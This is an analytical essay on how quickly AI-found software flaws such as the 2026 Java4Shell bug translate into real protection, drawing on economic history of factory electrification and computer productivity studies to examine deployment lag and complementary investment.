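# Complementary Investment and the Speed of Defensive AI: What Electrification and Computing Can and Cannot Tell Us

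## What does it mean to say that a defense is waiting for its complements?

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence that people use to prevent, detect, repair or recover from attacks and disasters. Much of the current work concerns software, where a model reads a program's code and looks for flaws that would let an intruder in. General models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which developers train for a wide range of tasks, have become good at this. How soon that skill will protect anyone is a separate question, and economists have studied a similar one. Electric motors and computers raised productivity only after firms had rebuilt their factories, procedures and skills around them.

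A flaw in Java, a programming language behind much of the world's business software, shows the gap on a small scale. In November 2026 the security firm Calif disclosed that its researcher Quang Luong had found the flaw in about an hour using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Luong needed two more hours to write a working attack, and Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) puts the total cost of AI use at less than $200. Oracle, which distributes Java, released a fix on November 17, the same day as an update covering 652 flaws across its products, according to Otto's *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (2026).

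After Oracle released its fix, hospitals still had to find and patch the affected copies. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) described technology staff searching internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for them. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that some copies are inside other companies' products and may not be listed in a hospital's software inventory. Two days after Oracle's release, Cisco, Red Hat and other suppliers were still working on their own fixes, as Kovacs reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (2026). On November 18, nobody knew how many hospitals had finished patching.

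The flaw did less harm than it might have. In *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026), an industry executive said a successful attack could interfere with clinical systems or patient information. But the flaw affects only newer versions of Java on certain recent processors, and each target needs a tailored attack. *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), a bulletin from the security company CrowdSec, recorded no mass exploitation as of November 30.

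A defense is waiting for its complements when the capability already exists and what remains is work like remediation. In security, remediation means all the work between finding a flaw and getting the fix running on users' machines: checking the report, writing a patch, testing it and installing it.

### General-purpose technologies and the spending around them

Some inventions require little of this work. A smoke alarm protects a house once somebody screws it to the ceiling. The inventions that require a great deal tend to be general-purpose technologies, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in 1995 by three criteria: they are pervasive (many industries use them), they keep improving, and they prompt further invention among the people who adopt them. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) judged in *The Productivity J-Curve* that AI, and machine learning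 in particular, meets all three. A fuzzer, which feeds a program odd inputs until it crashes, does not. It may improve every year, but it is a narrow tool, useful for almost nothing except testing software.

The need for further invention can cause delay. A general model with access to a hospital's network does nothing useful until someone has decided which systems it may inspect, who reads its findings, and what happens when it is wrong about an infusion pump. The hospital has no manual for these decisions because it is partly inventing the use.

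Complementary investment is spending on the redesign, training, data, procedures and equipment that a technology needs before it delivers its benefits. A household that buys an electric car may also have to pay for a charger and heavier wiring, which don't improve the car but make it less of a nuisance to own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list new business processes, managerial experience, worker training and software patches among the things that firms must build. Calif had made similar investments. Its staff first worked on pipelines and strategies for attack development, and AI agents then built most of the later attacks almost on their own. Luong had also audited a comparable piece of software a few months earlier. The famous hour therefore understates the work behind the discovery.

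Much of this spending produces intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as procedures, skills and software know-how, that accounts mostly omit. A restaurant, for example, may spend months of wages developing the routine by which six cooks get eighty meals out in an hour. It could not open without that routine, but its balance sheet lists the ovens and not the routine, and its accounts treat the wages as a running cost. A hospital's equivalents are an accurate list of what software runs where, a rehearsed way of taking a scanner out of service, and a technician who knows which ward can spare one on a given day. Two hospitals can pay for the same model and differ completely in these assets, and an outsider would have trouble seeing the difference in their accounts.

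Some of this delay makes systems safer, so even a well-run organization would keep it. A defense deployed instantly, without testing, might be worse. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, warned during the Java episode that patching so much so quickly makes systems less stable. Testing takes time because a bad update to a hospital machine can also hurt patients.

### From capability to coverage

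In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages of AI progress that people often treat as one: the invention of methods, the innovation that turns methods into products, the adoption of a product by a person or firm, and diffusion, the wider spread of adoption. It helps to give these stages more concrete names when discussing defense.

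- **Capability:** a model can do the defensive task.
- **Product:** someone has built a tool or a fix on that capability which others can use.
- **Adoption:** an organization uses it in its ordinary work.
- **Coverage:** the protection works for most of those who need it.

Coverage is stricter than diffusion because it takes into account which places need the protection. A protection that reached every large bank but no rural hospital would be widely diffused but have poor coverage. The deployment lag is the time from when a capability becomes available to when a protection based on it works at a place that needs it. Each place has its own lag, and a protection achieves coverage once the lag has ended at most of them.

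OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, has passed through part of the sequence. More than 100,000 healthcare providers use it, for over 200 million patients. The security firm AISLE ran its automated analyzer on the code and identified 39 issues, and the flaws have since been patched, according to SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software*. AISLE reports that the analyzer now checks new OpenEMR code before release. So the capability and the product exist, and the organization that maintains OpenEMR has adopted the product. Any provider that runs its own copy still has to install the corrected version, and neither announcement includes a count of those that have.

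Arguments about the speed of defensive AI often go wrong by taking evidence about one stage as evidence about another.

| Stage | Evidence that measures it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores | Whether the skill holds up in real working conditions |
| Product | Product launches and released fixes | Whether anyone uses them |
| Adoption | Surveys of organizations | How heavily they use the tool, and whether it works there |
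| Coverage | Counts of installed fixes, set against the number of machines that need them | Whether an intruder got in before the fix did |

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the tool's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The tool is an older kind of predictive model than today's general models, but this is a measurement problem, which a stronger model does not remove.

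Surveys have a different weakness, because they can count people who have used a tool without measuring how much they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but having used a tool is still different from relying on it. In security, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government finding that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. That figure doesn't measure how quickly businesses apply updates, since a firm with the policy can miss the deadline and a firm without one may have machines that update themselves.

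The word "patched" causes the most confusion, because developers use it for a fix they have released and hospitals use it for a fix they have installed. In January 2026, Oracle released a fix for another severe flaw, in its web server software. Attackers were exploiting the flaw in August, when CISA gave government security teams three days to install the seven-month-old fix, according to The Stack's *CISA spots Oracle bug exploitation seven months after patch* (2026). Applying a critical security update to hospital equipment takes an average of 491 days, according to *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026), which blames thin staffing and clinicians' fear of disrupting care. Even half that delay would be long, but the figure deserves some caution because it comes from a company announcing a project to shorten the delay.

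### Two versions of the claim

The claim that complements hold defenses back has a weaker and a stronger version. To distinguish them, let C be the date models become good enough for some defensive task, and L the deployment lag at a given organization. The defense arrives at that organization on date C + L.

On the weak version, complements add enough delay to matter, which in security means that they make L long compared with the time attackers need. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one research team watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw. Experts in the same article made a forecast that fits the weak version. They expected AI to find and patch flaws before attackers reach them in the long run, but only after two to three years in which attackers automate and defenders have yet to see the gains.

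On the strong version, complements rather than capability determine when defenses arrive. Once models are good enough, improving them further leaves L roughly unchanged, and only more or better-aimed spending on complements shortens it. In the Java case, if a hospital device takes 491 days to receive its update, the hour Luong spent finding the flaw is less than a hundredth of one percent of the total. A model that found it in a minute would make no noticeable difference to a patient.

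Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the strong version. They hold that their case for slow impact applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because products improve through repeated use and correction. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so developers have to try a tool inside the organization and fix what goes wrong, sometimes one organization at a time. Where errors could do serious harm, nobody will let them rush. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the whole economy. Defenders under attack may move faster than factory owners deciding whether to rewire, and a software fix is easier to spread than a new factory layout.

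The strong version also assumes that the capability already exists, and for software it largely does. As of December 2026, general models help find critical flaws in some of the world's most widely used programs and build working attacks on them. Google says its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, 2026). AI products such as AISLE's also draft repairs for people to review.

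Evidence against the weak version would include a run of protections that reached most of the people who needed them within days or weeks of becoming possible, with no redesign or retraining. It would also include a long lag with a cause other than missing complements. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge" organizations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching, and suggest that many of them spend little on defense because their managers do not expect an attack. If such a firm could install a fix tomorrow with its current staff but chooses not to, it lacks a motive rather than a complement. This distinction matters because counting every obstacle other than the model as a complement would make the strong version true by definition.

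If L shrank when models improved and nothing else changed, that would be evidence against the strong version. For example, a hospital with the same staff and budget might install fixes sooner because a new model came out. This could happen if AI agents became able to do the inventory, testing and installation themselves, because more capable models would then be supplying the complements. It would also be evidence against the strong version if organizations had every complement in place and still got no defense until a better model appeared.

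Something like that has already happened at Google, which used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that human reviewers had missed. The flaw was fixed before the code was released to the public. Murphy and Stone class Google among the leading-edge organizations, which have the staff and the will to turn a technical advance into defense quickly, so the missing piece was a capable model. By contrast, only 40% of UK businesses in the government's survey had adopted two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, which required no advance in AI. The strong version could therefore be true of a small hospital even in a year when it is false of Google.

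## Why did electric motors take forty years to transform factories?

Electric motors probably first drove machinery in an American factory in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not jump until the 1920s. Much of what economists know about the years between comes from the energy analyst Warren Devine, who followed the change through engineering journals and the proceedings of technical societies. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes four ways of getting power to a machine, three of which kept the shafts and belts of the steam age.

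### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a single large steam engine or water wheel usually powered the whole factory. It turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter countershafts, which drove the machines through more belts. Under this system, called direct drive, every machine had to stand in a row parallel to a shaft. Belts passed between floors through holes in the ceiling, and because fire spread through the holes, owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers. All the shafting turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Turning the shafting alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

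The first electric factories replaced the engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts, belts and pulleys, an arrangement called electric line shaft drive. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put its motors in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The current came over wires from a dam upriver, so a mill no longer had to stand beside its source of power, but the looms stayed where they were. Owners understood shafts and had to change only the part of the system that supplied power. A few older plants still used line shaft drive in the 1960s.

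In 1893 the owners of a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, needed a way to bring power from a nearby river, because transmitting it mechanically had proved impractical. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske each offered to generate direct current at the river and install large motors to turn the mill's line shafts. S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, offered seventeen 65-horsepower alternating-current motors, each hung from the ceiling and driving its own group of machines. This arrangement would reduce airborne dirt, take up no floor space, and avoid the sparks from direct-current motors, which were a fire hazard in air full of lint. The owners accepted Paine's bid, although it was the most expensive. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) identifies the mill as the first all-electric one and dates its opening to 1894.

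Paine was selling group drive. General Electric had already tried it at its own plant in Schenectady, New York, where 43 direct-current motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 shops, or about 120 feet per motor. The belts and countershafts remained, but each shop could now start and stop on its own, a breakdown in one did not stop the others, and each shop's shaft could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive by belts from a central shaft. Manufacturers also grouped related machines in specialized shops. Many paid less for fire insurance because they no longer needed belt holes in the floors and walls.

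Unit drive removed the shafting and gave each machine its own motor, so manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and more light reached the floor. Buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, connect unit drive with the single-story factory laid out in a line. An owner could also extend one department without rehanging shafts or halting the rest of the factory. The drawback was that unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity to run the same equipment, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. A group motor needed to meet only the group's average demand plus a margin, since the machines rarely all peaked together.

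### What the redesign was worth

Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which drive system factories used. Devine infers from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. Electric motors' share of all machine-driving capacity is better documented. The table shows this share alongside the economist John Kendrick's indexes of manufacturing productivity, in which 1879 equals 100.

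| Year | Electric share of capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled, yet output per hour rose by only 12% and output per unit of capital kept falling. Over the next decade, output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital rose by 52% after declining for forty years. Factories in 1929 produced 64% more than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and 8% more capital.

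Cheaper power could not have transformed factories, because power was a small part of what they spent. Devine estimates that driving the machinery, including the equipment and its upkeep, made up less than 10% of the total cost of a unit of output, and probably about 5%. At 5%, halving this cost would reduce total cost by 2.5%.

Now suppose that a better layout raises output by 25% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The factory spends the same amount on them but makes 1.25 times as many goods, so their cost per unit falls by 20%. If space, machines and workers account for half of total cost, the total cost per unit falls by 10%, four times the saving from cheaper power. Halving the cost of power would save more only if space, machines and workers accounted for less than an eighth of total cost, which would be unusual for a factory.

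The 25% is in line with what manufacturers reported. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker, summarizing their experience with electric driving, said that gains of 20% or 30% were frequent with the same space, machinery and number of workers. Firms that present their results at an engineers' meeting are probably the more successful ones, so the average gain may have been lower. But buyers came to care more about output than power. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts.

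### Why owners waited

If some manufacturers knew this by 1901, why did the rest take another twenty years? The economic historian Paul David took up this question in 1989 because of computers. Two years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos, or electric generators, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

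Factories were slow to electrify in large part because the old ones still worked. Suppose an existing steam-powered plant makes a product at a running cost of $80 a unit. A new electric plant would cut the running cost to $65, but paying for the plant would add $25 a unit, for a total of $90. A new steam plant would cost $80 plus the same $25, or $105. A firm that needs a new factory will therefore build an electric one, but a firm that already has the steam plant will keep it, because the money spent on the building can't be recovered and $80 is less than $90. Both choices are sensible, and they mean the better technology spreads only as fast as firms need new buildings.

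David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to this. Even owners who bought motors often added them to a shaft-driven plant, where the old equipment limited what the motors could do. In the 1920s the investment climate was favorable, and firms built new plants designed for electricity from the start.

Know-how was also scarce. In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David pointed out that the advantages of the new factory were clear in principle well before most firms could have built one. Somebody had to work out the details for each industry and site, and this work gradually produced a body of experienced architects and engineers. Managers also had to learn to run the new factories. Some electricity suppliers understood the problem. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to provide the engineering and installation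 free, since a factory that only attached motors to its existing machines might gain very little.

David used this history to argue that weak productivity figures did not show computers to be useless. Offices in the 1980s might resemble factories in 1900, with new machines in organizations designed around the old ones, and the gains might still be to come. Part of the paradox might also lie in measurement, which the later J-curve model makes precise. But David warned that the analogy has many limitations if taken very literally, and stressed that the route from one technology to the next depends on circumstances. Before any gains appear, defenders of the argument can also describe any disappointing decade as preparation, so they need independent evidence that the preparation is happening. For factories, new plants with a different layout would be such evidence.

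### How much of the wait was for better electricity?

Part of the delay came from electricity itself, which was not yet ready to power large factories. A longer 1982 report by Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives cost figures from 1891. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, while an engine of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could do it with as little as 1.5 pounds. A small workshop therefore saved money by buying electricity. At a common price of the time, five horsepower of electricity cost no more than the wages of the man needed to tend a small steam engine. A large plant already had cheap steam, and large amounts of direct current were expensive where utilities could supply them at all.

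The capacity figures in the same report fit this. Steam engines that drove machinery directly rose from 8.0 million horsepower in 1899 to 12.0 million in 1909, while electric motors rose from 0.5 million to 4.6 million. Manufacturers therefore added almost as much steam capacity as electric. Some of the new engines may have gone into extensions of plants that already had shafts, which would fit David's explanation, but four million horsepower is a lot of steam capacity to add if owners were only waiting for their old engines to wear out.

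The motors themselves had to improve. Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current induction motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it in 1892. It was smaller, simpler and cheaper than a direct-current motor and needed little attention, but its speed was hard to vary, and many machine tools needed several speeds. This limitation mattered less during the 1900s, as manufacturers bought more specialized tools that ran within a narrow range of speeds. Devine could not tell whether the cheap motors encouraged this specialization or resulted from it.

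Machine tools had to change too. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

Cheap power from outside the factory came late as well. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in manufacturing ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, so an owner who wanted motors often had to own a power station. By 1919, 57% ran on purchased electricity. Utilities had adopted steam turbines, which got cheaper per unit of power as they got larger, and had joined small local networks into regional ones. David and Wright say that the real price of utility power fell substantially after 1914–17, and that electrification gained real momentum only then.

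In the previous section, a defense arrives at C + L, where C is the date when the technology becomes good enough and L is the lag after that at a given organization. Counting from 1883 puts C too early for most factories. For a printer who needed a few horsepower, C came in the 1880s, and printers did adopt motors early. In 1889, printing and publishing had over a quarter of all motor capacity in manufacturing. For a large plant with good steam engines and no dam nearby, C might be as late as 1914 to 1917, and the jump in productivity began within about five years of that. Forty years is therefore too high an estimate of the time institutions need to absorb a new technology, because it includes many years when the technology was too expensive or did not suit the job.

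How much to subtract depends on what counts as part of the technology. A lathe designed around a motor is an invention by the people who use electricity, which is the kind of complement that theorists of general-purpose technologies have in mind, while a lower price per kilowatt-hour is not. I would put the redesigned lathe in L and the cheaper power in C, but much of the record falls between them.

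### Other causes of the 1920s jump

The labor market also changed after the war. Mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, stopped during the war, and legislation in 1921 and 1924 closed it off. Relative to the general price level, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the jump in productivity to the combination of two largely separate developments, the new factory and the new labor market.

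Economists have reasons to give electricity much of the credit for faster productivity growth in the 1920s. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that were electrifying most. But higher wages also affected every industry, so they may have contributed. Economists have also estimated electricity's share of the growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth left after subtracting growth in measured capital and labor. Damron reports that estimates by David and others credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of that growth in American manufacturing from 1919 to 1929, which leaves at least half to other causes.

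Faster productivity growth did not always accompany electrification. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) separated long-run trends from business cycles in four countries. They found that growth in output per worker accelerated along with electrification in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany, where growth averaged 2.8% a year from 1925 to 1938, compared with 2.7% from 1902 to 1913. They also found that most of the American acceleration occurred between 1906 and 1924, so it was earlier and more gradual than the ten-year indexes suggest.

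Ristuccia and Solomou's later paper, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, was less favorable. They added France, measured electricity use per worker, and found no general productivity boost across the five countries. They then compared 108 British industries using census data for 1930 and 1935, and found at best a moderate link between electricity and output per worker. They also criticized Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), who had sided with David in *General purpose technologies*, for judging the productivity gain by eye from a smoothed trend line.

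This is good evidence against the idea that a boom always follows the arrival of electricity. It is weaker evidence against David's explanation, which predicts that gains depend on rebuilding factories. Electricity use per worker does not show whether a factory has changed its layout, and five years starting in a slump is a short time to look for results. By the paper's own figures, the other four countries in the mid-1930s used about as much electricity per worker as the United States had in 1920, just before most of its gains. British manufacturers also paid roughly 50% more for electricity than American ones.

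### Does electricity fit the theory?

Economists disagree about which inventions count as general-purpose technologies. Ristuccia and Solomou cite the economic historian Alexander Field, who surveyed eleven published lists and found that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all of them. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas concluded in 2004 that even electricity did not qualify. They studied patents that publicly traded companies had obtained in the 1920s and used later citations to see how widely the inventions had influenced other fields.

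In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, Petralia (2017) replied with patents from a longer period, 1860 to 1930, and found that electricity did meet criteria based on patent data. The longer period matters because a sample from the 1920s starts when the technology was already mature. Sprague's practical motor, which made direct-current drive above one horsepower reliable, dates from 1885, and Tesla's motor dates from 1888.

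*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) objected to using patents for this purpose and studied Swedish industry instead. It tested for a stable long-run relationship between electrification and energy productivity (output per unit of energy), and found a clear effect in branches that used electricity for several purposes. That supports the claim that electricity had wide uses, but is weak evidence about output per worker, where the American gains were so large. Patents also miss some of the labor savings, because a manufacturer who moves the drill next to the lathe may save a great deal of labor without inventing anything patentable.

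### What local records show about the delay

National figures mix factories that could buy cheap power with factories that could not. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, separated them using census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Some industries had needed a lot of power before electricity. The researchers measured the productivity gap between these industries and others in counties within 70 kilometers of an early hydroelectric plant, and compared it with the same gap in counties farther away. This comparison removes the effects of advantages that a county gave to all its industries and of trends that affected an industry everywhere.

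Electricity raised productivity quickly in the places that could get it. By 1900, productivity was growing faster in power-intensive industries near hydropower. By 1920, nearness to hydropower was associated with a 10% larger rise in output per worker for an industry at the 75th percentile of power use than for one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, power-intensive industries near hydropower also used more capital and employed a wider variety of occupations, with a smaller share of medium-skilled craftsmen. But when Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long delay.

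This is the most serious challenge to the idea that factories needed decades to reorganize, because where power was cheap, the first round of changes took only years. It does not show that reorganization was unimportant, since these factories did reorganize, and the researchers cannot fully separate its effect from that of cheaper energy. Their data also do not identify unit drive, so a second, larger payoff may not have come until the 1920s.

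Damron studied individual factories, using reports that North Carolina collected between 1905 and 1926. The cotton data cover 714 mills. Over that period, the share of these mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%. Damron compared each mill with itself over time to avoid crediting electricity with the success of mills that were already well run. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Additional capital and energy explained little of the rise in output per worker, and neither night shifts nor better products accounted for it. Reorganization remains a plausible cause, but the reports show only whether a mill used electricity, not how it distributed the power.

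In the same records, factories on water power were less likely to electrify than those on steam, which Damron attributes to the money that owners had already sunk in their waterworks. Partnerships and individual owners were less likely to electrify than corporations, probably because they found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydropower plant made electrification more likely, but only within about 30 kilometers. The waterworks fit David's account of owners keeping old plant that still worked. But expertise in designing electric factories would not have helped a partnership that could not borrow or a mill 50 kilometers from the nearest hydropower plant.

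## What did firms have to change before computers paid off?

Robert Solow made his remark about computers in *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), a review of Stephen Cohen and John Zysman's book *Manufacturing Matters*. Cohen and Zysman had argued that programmable automation was a revolution in manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, since that would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. Solow called this a "cop-out". He wrote that everyone felt a technological revolution had happened, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including in Japan. Economists now call this the Solow paradox.

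American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.2% a year to 0.3%. *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (DeLong 2003) dates the slowdown to the early 1970s, when most offices had no computers, so computers probably did not cause it. The puzzle was why twenty years of buying computers did not reverse the slowdown.

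One possible reason computers did little for growth at first is that there were too few of them. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, put this first in a list of common explanations: computers were a small share of the capital stock, even though people saw many of them. In growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. Suppose computers account for 1% of national income and the stock of them grows by 20% a year. They then add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss. If their share later doubles and the stock grows by 30% a year, they add 0.6 points. Growth would then pick up even if no firm had reorganized.

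Growth in US output per hour did pick up, from about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995 to about 2.8% from 1995 to 2004, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of the pickup in the late 1990s. Growth then fell back to about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Syverson's *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2016) found that growth in manufacturing output per hour had also fallen in 17 of 20 countries with data.

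Economists had to compare firms to find out whether the good decade came from having more computers or from using them better, because national totals cannot show which.

### When two changes are worth more together

The firm studies test for complementarity, meaning that the gain from computers and reorganization together exceeds the sum of the gains from each alone. Suppose a parts warehouse can install computers, let the packers decide what to restock, or do both. The table shows invented numbers for the orders it ships per day.

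| | Supervisors decide | Packers decide |
|---|---|---|
| No computers | 100 | 104 |
| Computers | 97 | 125 |

Computers alone reduce the warehouse's output by 3 orders a day, because packers now type in every order and still wait for a supervisor to approve it. Letting packers decide without a supervisor, but with no computers, adds 4 orders a day, though they have to walk the shelves to see what is running low. The two separate effects sum to a gain of 1 order a day, but making both changes together adds 25. The difference of 24 is the complementarity. Once the warehouse has reorganized, adding computers raises output by 21 orders a day instead of lowering it by 3.

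A manager who tries one change at a time, which is normally good practice, would see the computers fail to help and might send them back. Averages can mislead as well. If nine warehouses out of ten buy computers without reorganizing and the tenth does both, average output falls by 0.2 orders a day, even though the tenth warehouse's output rises by 25.

Real firms have ended up in the lower left of the table, or close to it. *The Matrix of Change* (Brynjolfsson, Renshaw and Van Alstyne, 1997) describes a maker of medical products, called MacroMed in the paper, that bought computer-controlled machines so that it could switch quickly between products. The workers kept running them in long batches. One said that the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine for changeovers, which had been true of the old equipment. Management eventually set up the new machines at a separate site with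 younger workers who had not learned the old habits. The results were so good that managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors, who could buy the same machines, from seeing how MacroMed used them.

### What the firm studies measured

An early study, *Computers and Economic Growth*, covered 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992, with combined output of about $1.8 trillion a year. Firms with more computers produced significantly more, after allowing for their other capital, labor and research spending. This was evidence against the idea that computers did nothing, but it did not show what else the successful firms were doing.

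Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied this in a 2002 article on roughly 300 large American firms. They combined records of each firm's computers with a survey about who made decisions at work. The more decentralized firms used self-managing teams and let employees set the pace and method of their own jobs, while others left these choices to supervisors. Firms with more computers tended to be more decentralized and to employ better-educated workers. Computers also contributed more to output in the decentralized firms, as in the warehouse table.

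The evidence on output is thinner than later citations suggest. As *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* points out, the article was mainly about the demand for skilled labor and dealt with productivity "more peripherally". The survey recorded each firm's organization only once, in 1995 or 1996, after the years covered by the computer data, so it could not show whether a firm had decentralized before buying computers, afterwards, or decades earlier for some other reason.

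Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, used stock prices to estimate how much investment company accounts leave out. If investors value a firm correctly, its price should reflect everything useful it owns, including its procedures and skills. They found that each extra dollar of computers was associated with about $12 of market value, whereas a dollar of ordinary plant and equipment was associated with much closer to $1. They attributed most of the other $11 to intangible capital that firms had built up alongside the computers. If computers alone created that value, every firm would buy more of them until the advantage disappeared. The premium was larger in firms with the decentralized practices from the survey.

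Some of the $11 may have nothing to do with computers. A firm with a strong brand and a good chief executive will have a high share price, and it may also have the money to buy a lot of computers. Investors can also misjudge what firms are worth, and in the 1990s they were often too optimistic. The estimate is best taken as a sign that the unrecorded investment was several times larger than the investment in hardware. *Beyond computation* (2000), a review by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, gives a more cautious figure. It says that the total capital associated with computers may be five or more times what the usual measures record.

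*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared changes in computer use with changes in output at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Computers contributed about as much to output as their cost would predict over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms had spent the intervening time on slow, expensive complements, such as new ways of organizing work.

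Errors in the data could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a survey miscounts a firm's computers by a few hundred each year. Over one year, the miscount may be larger than the real change, which weakens the measured link between computers and output and makes computers look less useful than they are. Over seven years, the real change is much larger than the miscount, so the estimated return rises even if the true return never changed. But computers would then have earned far more than their cost from the first year. Unrecorded investment would still be the most likely explanation for such high returns, and only the evidence about how long that investment took would be weaker.

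Five to seven years, if about right, is a long time in a contest with attackers but far shorter than the forty years often quoted for electric motors. The estimate is also for big firms changing how they worked across the whole business, not for installing a security fix.

### American owners and British plants

Productivity growth sped up in the United States after 1995 but not in Europe, although European firms could buy the same computers. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied this difference in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012). They compared American-owned plants in Britain with British-owned plants and with plants that had other foreign owners. All the plants faced the same national laws, and the researchers allowed for differences between industries.

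The American-owned plants got more output from their computers. The gap was widest in industries that used information technology heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade, which also drove the acceleration in the United States. Plants with other foreign owners did not have the same advantage, so being part of a multinational could not explain the gap.

Bloom and colleagues also found that when an American multinational took over a British plant, the plant's computers became more productive. Takeovers by other multinationals had no such effect. They then matched computer data for firms in several European countries with a survey of management practices. Most of the American advantage was associated with what they called people management. American firms were quicker to promote and reward good workers and to retrain or remove poor ones. A firm that can move people around and change their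 pay can presumably reorganize around new software more easily.

The earlier studies compared firms that had chosen their own organization. This evidence adds to them because a new owner brought the organization to these plants from outside. But the buyers chose which plants to take over, and they may have picked ones that would have done well with computers anyway. *Recent Advances in the Empirics of Organizational Economics*, a survey by the same three economists, reports that foreign multinationals in general appear better managed and more decentralized. The comparison with other multinationals is therefore valuable, because a general advantage of foreign ownership should have helped their plants too.

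### Electronic health records

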